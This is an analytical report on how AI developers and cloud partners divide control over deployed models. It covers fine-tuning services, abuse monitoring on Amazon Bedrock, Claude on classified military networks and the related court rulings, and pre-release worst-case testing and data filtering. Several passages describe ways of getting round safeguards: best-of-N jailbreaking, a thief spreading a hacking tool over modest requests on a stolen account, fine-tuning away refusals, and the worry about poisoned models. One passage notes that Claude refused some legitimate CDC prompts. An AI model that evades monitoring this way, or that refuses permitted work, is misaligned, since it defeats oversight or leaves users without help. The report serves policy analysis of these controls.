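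During training, Thinking Machines has much the same powers as OpenAI. It can review what customers upload and immediately suspend an account if the customer poses a security risk or breaks the rules. The terms allow it to monitor customers but do not require it to. When a contract ends, the company will try to keep the customer's weights available for another 30 days, unless it ended the contract because of a breach. A customer removed for abuse can therefore no longer download the model, but keeps any copy already downloaded. Only written rules apply to downloaded copies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, covers the company's published weights and "any modified version", and forbids removing the safeguards. The company has no technical means of enforcing the policy on somebody else's machine.

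Releasing these derivatives probably adds little risk, because anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded the same open model and trained it without Tinker. The service makes training more convenient, and it also gives somebody a chance to notice a dangerous training file, a chance that does not exist when people train the model on their own machines.

### OpenAI closes its service

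On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced the end of self-serve fine-tuning and stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. After that, OpenAI will keep existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models.

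OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, for most customers on 14 January 2027. A customer that trained a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day could use it for about a week. OpenAI had already scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, so every model on its supervised fine-tuning list will be gone by mid-January. OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, three months ahead, although its published policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to keep using their models by buying dedicated capacity.

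OpenAI's stated reasons are commercial. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company tells customers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Fewer customers therefore need fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but costs too much and carries too much risk, for providers as well as customers. The burden on providers may include checking customers' fine-tuned models, though OpenAI did not mention safety. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another thread on the company's forum, suspects a shortage of computing power.

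The same thread opens with a customer asking whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. It mostly would be, because the customer never had the weights, though they keep the training data and can reuse it elsewhere.

Providers have practical reasons to retire fine-tuned models along with their base model. They can store a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small set of changes that works only on top of the original, but then the original has to stay in service as long as anyone uses the adapter. A complete separate copy avoids this but may take up machines for a single customer. Retiring the fine-tuned models also helps with safety, because a developer that withdrew a dangerous model but left them running would still be serving versions of it.

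Providers choose the exact timing, however, and Microsoft's policy differs from OpenAI's. Microsoft lets derivatives of GPT-4.1 run for another year after it retires the base model and ends training on it, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. Derivatives of GPT-4o can run on Microsoft's service until 31 March 2027, about ten weeks longer than on OpenAI's. Amazon's policy is closer to OpenAI's. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since September 2026, customers can't start new fine-tuning once Amazon has scheduled a model for retirement. They can keep using existing derivatives until the retirement date, after which requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider.

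### Where the customers go

OpenAI's closure of its supervised fine-tuning service has plausibly pushed some former customers to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without supervision, but there is very little evidence about how many have switched. Sawers points out that people can still fine-tune open models exactly as before, but gives no figures. VentureBeat reported that companies unable to afford training a model from scratch were turning to heavily fine-tuned open models, but that report predates OpenAI's announcement and concerns the cost of training, not the loss of a fine-tuning service.

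Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems, as saying that a few specialised firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, on their own clusters. Voss says everyone else has stopped changing the model and works on the prompts, tools and tests around it. Both Arize and Tessl, the company that published Sawers's article, sell products for that second kind of work, so they have an interest in this being true. If Voss is right, most of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will end up on ordinary hosted models, over which OpenAI has more control than it had over the customers' fine-tuned models.

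The number of customers involved may be modest. Microsoft has "hundreds of customers" using fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, its most popular models for fine-tuning, according to davevoutila. OpenAI's own total could be much larger. Customers that still need a specially trained model can also use another managed service. Sawers lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock as remaining options, although a company that had tuned GPT-4.1 might find Claude 3 Haiku a poor substitute.

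The insurer could probably use a newer model with a careful prompt instead, since better instruction-following helps most with tasks like sorting letters. A company with more unusual needs, or one that has just lost a model it paid to train, has a stronger reason to download an open model and repeat the training on its own machines, where no provider would screen the training file or test the resulting model.

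## Split control when a cloud partner runs the model

Companies can buy access to some closed models from a cloud company instead of the developer. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude, and some customers prefer this because their lawyers and security teams have already approved the cloud company. The cloud company may then hold the customer's account and the logs, while the developer knows more about how its model can go wrong, so neither can do the whole job of an abuse team alone.

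### How a request passes through Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is an AWS service that runs models from many developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, AWS hosts and manages Bedrock, and the technology Anthropic supplies doesn't give Anthropic access to customers' content there. Claude's weights therefore run in an environment that AWS operates, but the terms don't cover whether anyone at AWS could inspect or copy the weights.

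AWS also tries to keep its own staff from accessing customers' data, a policy it calls zero operator access. It says its operators have no technical means of reaching that data in Mantle, its newer engine for running models on Bedrock. AWS generally relies on automated detection of abuse, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes exceptions for child sexual abuse material and for certain models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

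AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers now get access to most models automatically and must block any they don't want their staff to use. Anthropic also requires first-time customers to fill in a form giving their company name, website, industry and intended use, and whether the users will be inside or outside the company. But according to AWS's *Request access to models*, customers get access as soon as they submit the form, which leaves no time for anyone to review their answers first. One form from an organisation's main account covers all its other accounts, and customers who send requests through Mantle's own web address don't need the form.

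The form may help an investigator later, but it does little to control who gets access. It seems to matter more in GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for US government work, where the answers determine whether the customer gets access. Anthropic is also much stricter about Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use.

A customer accepts Anthropic's terms as well as AWS's when it first uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller and reproduces its August 2025 terms. These require the customer to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable questions about its identity and use. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. AWS's own responsible AI policy also covers other companies' models, so every request must comply with both companies' rules.

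A request can then fail because the model's training leads it to refuse or because Bedrock's own protections block the request. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* acknowledges that these mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a healthcare provider processing notes from crisis interventions. Some developers grant exceptions to their policies, so a customer may have to ask the developer for permission even though it uses the model through AWS. Claude Fable 5 has a further layer that sends risky requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to Opus 4.8.

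How much traffic AWS keeps for abuse review depends on the model. It keeps none from Opus 4.8, only classifier-flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, and all traffic from Fable 5 for up to 30 days. When Fable 5 passes a risky request to Opus 4.8, both policies are involved. In June, AWS specified that Opus 4.8's rules applied to the answer, so a reviewer might have seen the request but not the answer.

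If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation. If the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, AWS may suspend their access to one model or to all of Bedrock. The email goes to the address on the AWS account, so AWS advises customers to make sure somebody reads it.

New versions arrive on Bedrock as separate models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a launch date of 1 September 2026 and says AWS will not retire the model before 1 September 2027. Customers can therefore stay on it although Fable 5.2 is now available. Improvements to the newer model reach only customers who switch, whereas changes to the classifiers can also reach those who stay on Fable 5.1.

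### The data-sharing requirement for Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, companies that developed models for Bedrock did not see customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) says Bedrock passed many customers' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee.

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, AWS began requiring customers to turn on a setting that let it retain their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. If a customer left the setting off, Bedrock refused their requests to Fable 5. Anthropic required all traffic to be retained for 30 days and also required human review. AWS changed its contract the same day. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a new clause in which customers who opt in instruct AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic for abuse detection.

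Anthropic wanted the logs because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95%. A filter that checked each request separately might miss the successful one because each would look only slightly odd. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until someone examines many requests together.

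Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Checking customers at admission can't stop this, because the misuse comes from someone else using an honest customer's account.

Customers objected to both the sharing and the way AWS introduced it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in an essay for Securosis that Bedrock had been valuable because it was neutral between customers and developers, and that AWS had given this up. Companies would have to amend their data agreements and reconsider their legal basis for sending data to the models. European customers also had to consider that the US CLOUD Act could subject the retained data to American legal requests. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the requirement a "deal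 breaker", and another who had health data covered by an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic.

Anthropic's safeguards address only part of this problem. By default, none of its staff can read retained conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process that records every access. This should reassure a customer worried about employees snooping, but it doesn't help a hospital that has no legal right to share the data with Anthropic.

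Farris's complaint about the launch is harder to answer. Anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for an entire account with one command, and AWS did not warn security teams that the command existed. AWS logged some of these changes separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools might miss them. AWS provided a way to block the setting across an organisation, but Farris found that it published the instructions only after the launch.

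The two companies also gave different accounts of where the data went. AWS warned customers that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary", while Anthropic says in its support article that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Farris guessed that both could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. It is still unclear whether Anthropic ever received or read any Bedrock traffic.

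### AWS takes over the review

Anthropic changed its data retention policy less than three months after the launch. According to Willing, the company had talked to more than 100 business customers, and many of them, especially in regulated industries, understood why it kept data but found it difficult to use models that required it. Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models because of the policy.

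ConductAtlas shows that on 1 September AWS removed the clause in its terms about transferring content to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the sharing setting as a legacy option that shares nothing. Customers of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must instead let AWS keep their traffic for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review it. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access but does not receive the content.

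This removes most of the neutrality objection, but it also separates the people who read the logs from the people who know the model best. Anthropic can require AWS to look for abuse, but it depends on AWS to report what it finds.

Until Anthropic finishes a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, for internal purposes only. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026. The new system will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, under their own encryption keys, and AWS expects the monitoring to be automated, with no human review required. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply during the exemption, and that the company may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But without stored traffic, neither company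 can search past use for the slow attacks that were Anthropic's reason for retaining data.

This arrangement is easier to defend because the exemption is limited to selected customers. A bank, for example, has good reason to stop a thief it finds using its account. But the new system would be a poor check on a customer that was itself the attacker, particularly since, as Willing reports, customers will be able to decide who reviews flagged activity.

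### Microsoft, Google and the service Anthropic runs on AWS

Microsoft gives customers of its Azure service for OpenAI's models more say over filtering. By default, its filters block hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm rated medium or high in severity, in both requests and answers. Separate filters check requests for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text or code. When a filter blocks something, the customer learns which category caused it. Customers can configure all of these filters.

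This would let the healthcare provider with the crisis notes adjust the self-harm filter without asking OpenAI. It also means that two customers using the same OpenAI model may have quite different protections, and OpenAI can't infer from Microsoft's defaults which protections a particular customer is using. Fable 5 customers can't adjust Anthropic's classifiers in this way. They need approval for Mythos 5 to use the model without its usual limits.

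OpenAI's closed models are also on Bedrock, where eligible customers can ask AWS to exempt them from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic. Willing reports that in August OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for abuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers.

Google's arrangement for Claude resembles Bedrock's. Anthropic's terms describe Google as hosting and managing the service, which they call by its older name, Vertex AI. Customers have to turn on data retention to use Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's article doesn't specify whether Google's staff or Anthropic's review flagged traffic on Google's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, a company with zero retention needs a separate Azure subscription for these models. In the article, Anthropic promises Bedrock and Google customers that retained data will stay with their cloud provider,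 but it makes no such promise to Foundry customers.

Anthropic also runs Claude Platform on AWS, a service that customers reach through AWS. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains that customers keep their AWS credentials and permissions, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. Anthropic handles the retained data as it does for its direct customers, so one company again holds the logs and can act on them. This is the simplest arrangement for controlling abuse, but customers who chose Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic will see it as a disadvantage.

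The two AWS services are easy to confuse, both in name and in how they divide control. A company that moved a project from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS might still sign in with the same credentials, but Anthropic, not AWS, would then monitor its traffic.

### How shared control can fail

When a cloud partner runs a developer's model, each company may assume the other is dealing with a problem, or they may give conflicting commands. Leveson warns of both risks when two controllers share a process.

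A thief with a stolen Bedrock account could use Opus 4.8 for weeks to write parts of a hacking tool, keeping each request modest enough that the model doesn't refuse. AWS would not store the traffic, and Anthropic would not receive it. The thief could continue because Anthropic's staff might reasonably trust AWS's automated detection, while AWS's staff might reasonably trust the model's refusal training and Anthropic's usage policy.

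Retaining Fable traffic makes this problem less likely but doesn't remove it. Anthropic knows that it has required human review, but if AWS's reviewers had time for only a small share of the flagged traffic, Anthropic might believe in a safeguard that barely existed. In Leveson's terms, its process model would be wrong. AWS could correct it by regularly reporting how much traffic it flags, how much of that its staff read, and what they do about it.

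The companies can also reach opposite decisions because they have different information. Anthropic might allow a security firm to test break-in techniques that its policy normally restricts. An AWS reviewer who didn't know about the exception might mistake the tests for an attack and suspend the firm, perhaps while it was defending a client. Anthropic could prevent this mistake by giving AWS a list of approved customers.

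The opposite error, missing real misuse, is harder to prevent. An attacker could spread a campaign over Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's direct service, so that each company saw only a few odd requests. Anthropic might recognise the pattern if it could see all three, but its cloud partners hold part of the evidence. AWS has a different advantage, since it could notice the same account misusing both Claude and an OpenAI model. Sharing every prompt would raise the privacy objection again. The companies could share less, such as the wording of a new jailbreak or a warning about a suspicious account, though even this might reveal something about a customer.

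### What the public terms settle

The published terms are fairly clear about who can act on Bedrock. They are much less clear about when anybody has to.

| Step for Fable models on Bedrock | What the terms settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | AWS keeps all traffic unless the customer has an exemption | AWS promises "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic requires "at least" 30 |
| Review suspected abuse | AWS's staff do any human review | How quickly they must act, and whether they can read only flagged traffic |
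| Suspend a customer | AWS and Anthropic each reserve the right | When either must use it, and what happens if they disagree |
| Warn the other company | AWS does not share customers' content with Anthropic | Whether AWS must report an abuser, or Anthropic a new attack |

AWS's documentation is unclear about which traffic humans may review. Its abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its retention page allows review of any request. The difference matters to a law firm deciding whether to put a client's papers into Fable.

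Anthropic's right to suspend a Bedrock customer may also be indirect in practice. Anthropic has no access to the customer's space on AWS, so it would probably have to ask AWS to cut the customer off. AWS acted promptly on such a request in June, but a US government order had prompted it. AWS might not act as promptly in a disagreement over one valuable customer.

AWS and Anthropic may have settled these points in their own agreement. The terms they publish for customers deal more with who bears a loss. AWS holds customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and generate with it, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for its partners' clouds. Neither provision requires either company to look for abuse.

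Split control can be awkward when someone breaks into an account. Under the August 2025 terms in AWS's collection, a Bedrock customer that thinks this has happened must promptly tell Anthropic. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to pass the warning on to AWS, which runs the account and holds any logs.

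## Closed models installed in a customer's isolated network

A developer can lose most of its control over a model without publishing anything. Once a customer runs the model on a closed network, the developer may be unable to read the requests, change the model or switch it off.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude on the classified networks of the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Many of the details became public only because Anthropic sued the department in March 2026. The department had accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, so Anthropic had to explain how little it could do to a model after delivering it.

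### Claude on classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified networks. One reason was that it was the easiest to run on AWS, the largest supplier of the department's warfighting cloud.

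Judge Rita Lin describes the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

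### The alleged veto

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused the day before, and on the 27th Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from supplying the department's national security systems, either directly or through a contractor.

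Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto". He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

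Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the department had crossed the company's limits, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record name the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to this use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

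The memo treats a usage policy and a remote switch as parts of one threat, although only the switch would let Anthropic act on the model itself.

### What Anthropic could still do

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described Anthropic's control over deployed Claude models in a declaration that the department did not rebut. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Anthropic also can't quietly update it, because changing the model means training a new one and replacing the old one. Before the replacement, the department and its cloud providers test the new model on prompts that imitate real work, and the department decides whether to approve it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

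Anthropic argued the same in April in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington. In its opening brief, the company denied having a "kill switch" or any access to Claude after deployment, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

The department changed its argument as the litigation went on. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risk from new versions. The department's lawyers later told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned model.

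This is a more serious worry, because tests can miss a model that misbehaves only in rare conditions. OpenAI's fine-tuning checks missed one. But any developer's model carries this risk, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

Ramasamy's account implies roughly this division of control:

| Control | Who held it | Main limit |
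|---|---|---|
| Train the model, including its refusals | Anthropic | Ends at delivery |
| Set usage terms | Anthropic | Anthropic can't see a breach |
| Offer a new version | Anthropic | The department must test and approve it |
| End supply | Anthropic | The installed copy keeps working |
| Read prompts and suspend users | The department and its contractors | They must choose to look |
| Install, replace or shut down the model | The department and its cloud providers | They depend on Anthropic for a corrected version |

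Ending supply puts pressure on a customer slowly. Defense One's sources thought the department would need at least three months, and perhaps more than a year, to replace Claude. Anthropic could therefore have caused real trouble by refusing to deliver the next version, but it could not have stopped an operation that week. The government could also resist. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions, and when he announced the designation, he ordered the company to continue its services for up to six months. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

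The usage terms were weak for a different reason. Anthropic could learn of a breach only by being told or by asking. The executive may have questioned the contractor to find out, though the record doesn't show what prompted the question. The department then used the question as evidence that Anthropic was dangerous. Other suppliers may conclude that they should not ask, and a usage policy has very little force if the supplier is afraid to ask whether customers follow it.

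### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that this definition covers hidden acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She set the designation aside but left the department free to choose another supplier.

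The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that motive doesn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this.

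The majority also addressed the lack of a kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using models that are "trapped in amber".

The two courts disagree less about the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Leveson separates a system's development from its operation. Judge Lin was mostly concerned with operation, where Anthropic had no control, while the D.C. Circuit majority emphasised development, where Anthropic had a great deal. A customer that needs regular new versions depends on whoever trains them, no matter how well it guards its network.

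But the majority's reading is far too broad, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The department's supporters have a reasonable point about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which nobody disputed the department could do, but a much weaker reason to classify an openly stated contract restriction legally with sabotage.

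The designation under the 2018 law remains in place. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

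### OpenAI's arrangement

Newsday reported that OpenAI made its own deal to supply the US military after Anthropic's talks broke down. OpenAI reportedly keeps its model in the cloud and runs its own safeguards around it. Cloud hosting alone doesn't guarantee a developer access, since Claude ran on AWS's cloud and Anthropic still couldn't reach it. OpenAI's control depends more on whether it operates the filters and can see what they catch. If it does, it can block a request as it arrives, correct a bad filter without waiting for the department to install a new model, and notice signs of misuse.

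OpenAI would then have more of an operational veto, in the technical sense, than Anthropic ever had. It seems odd that the department would accept this from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for a power Anthropic lacked. The most likely explanation is that the department cared more about the contract than the technology. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term that the department considered essential.

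It is also possible that OpenAI's safeguards restrict very little. Amodei took this view in an internal memo, later leaked to the press, calling the reported safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of the department's break with his own company, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

### Who gains and who loses

A copy of Claude Fable 5 on an isolated network would have kept working when Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide in one evening in June. A military has obvious reasons to want that continuity, but the customer then has to do the work of the developer's abuse team. It is not clear that the department was ready to do so. Defense One reported in February that the department was still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

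If the developer runs the safeguards, the customer gets corrections sooner. But the customer has to give the developer's software, and possibly its staff, access to secret requests, and a filter may block a legitimate request at a critical moment. Michael's fear that a model could stop working during a mission applies better to this arrangement than to the one Anthropic had.

The developer can't interfere with a model in an isolated network, so its promise not to interfere is easy to believe. But it also may never find out whether the model behaves as trained in use. A developer that runs the safeguards can find out, but it then shares more of the responsibility for what it lets through, and it may come under pressure to loosen a filter whenever the customer complains.

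Outsiders can see very little under either arrangement. If the department used an isolated copy of Claude for mass surveillance, only the department and its contractors might know. With OpenAI's reported arrangement, a second organisation might notice, although secrecy rules would probably limit whom its staff could tell. Defense One noted that the department had set its own policy limits on autonomous weapons but Congress had passed none, so a supplier's contract was one of the few written limits that the department could not change alone.

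Claude Gov's monitor offers a partial remedy because it already scores prompts for risk. The government could give an inspector outside the chain of command the right to read the scores and the prompts rated riskiest. No secret material would have to leave the network, and Anthropic would gain no power over operations.

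## What the developer can settle before publishing weights

A developer that delivers a model to an isolated network can still offer its customer a corrected version. One that publishes weights has no relationship with most of the people who use them, so it has to do nearly all its safety work before publishing. In Leveson's terms, it controls the model's development but gives up control of its operation, and its last strong control action is deciding whether to publish.

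The decision to publish concerns more than the developer's own model, because other people will fine-tune the weights and pass on the results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises developers to assess the whole range of models that others could make. Nobody can test all of these, but a developer can try to build the most dangerous one and test it.

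### Worst-case testing

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI took the role of an attacker, using its own training methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train such a model from scratch.

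They first trained a version that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. They then trained for skill in biology, using specialist data and practice in searching the web, and in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it.

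In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, but still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking practice barely helped. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and gpt-oss often failed for mundane reasons such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early.

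OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, even though the release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology.

The team fine-tuned only its own gpt-oss, so the comparison with other open models was not quite fair. The others may be more dangerous than their scores would lead readers to think. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so the error is on the cautious side.

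I worry more about the estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case. The training dataset was fairly small and the surrounding tools were simple. The team also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Future attackers will have better methods to use on the same weights, so the study estimates only what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025.

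In a narrower test, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned versions of Inkling and its smaller sibling, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. But the company trained them only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained for skill, so the test reveals less about what a well-funded specialist could add. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which tested it on weapons and hacking.

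A worst-case test depends on which attacker the developer assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that developers should specify the attacker before they start testing, which OpenAI largely did. The paper also quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

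### Removing hazardous material from the training data

An attacker can fine-tune a model to output information it was trained to withhold. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to supply it, which is usually harder.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used two filters to remove material related to biological weapons. The first picked out documents containing at least two words from a list that included "pathogen". The second, a small classifier, then separated the hazardous documents from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

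The researchers tested the models on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one. When the answer options weren't shown together, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

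The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that relied on the best existing safeguards added after training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered well when the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could therefore get round much of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search engine directly. That is reassuring if the model is weak, but less so if it can combine twenty papers into a plan that a novice couldn't have worked out. A second safeguard, added after training, made it harder for the models to use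 such text, but no defence in the study held up when someone both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to frontier models. The models in the study were small and weaker than others of their size, and a stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data than running more steps. Other researchers spent over $200,000 making the dataset and tests used in the study, even though these cover fairly harmless material.

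OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, then compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. The two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues infer that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that model cards often lack the details needed to compare methods. The OpenAI and O'Brien results seem compatible, because a model that reads half as much about a subject may still learn most of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore of little use unless the developer also explains how much it removed and how it tested the result.

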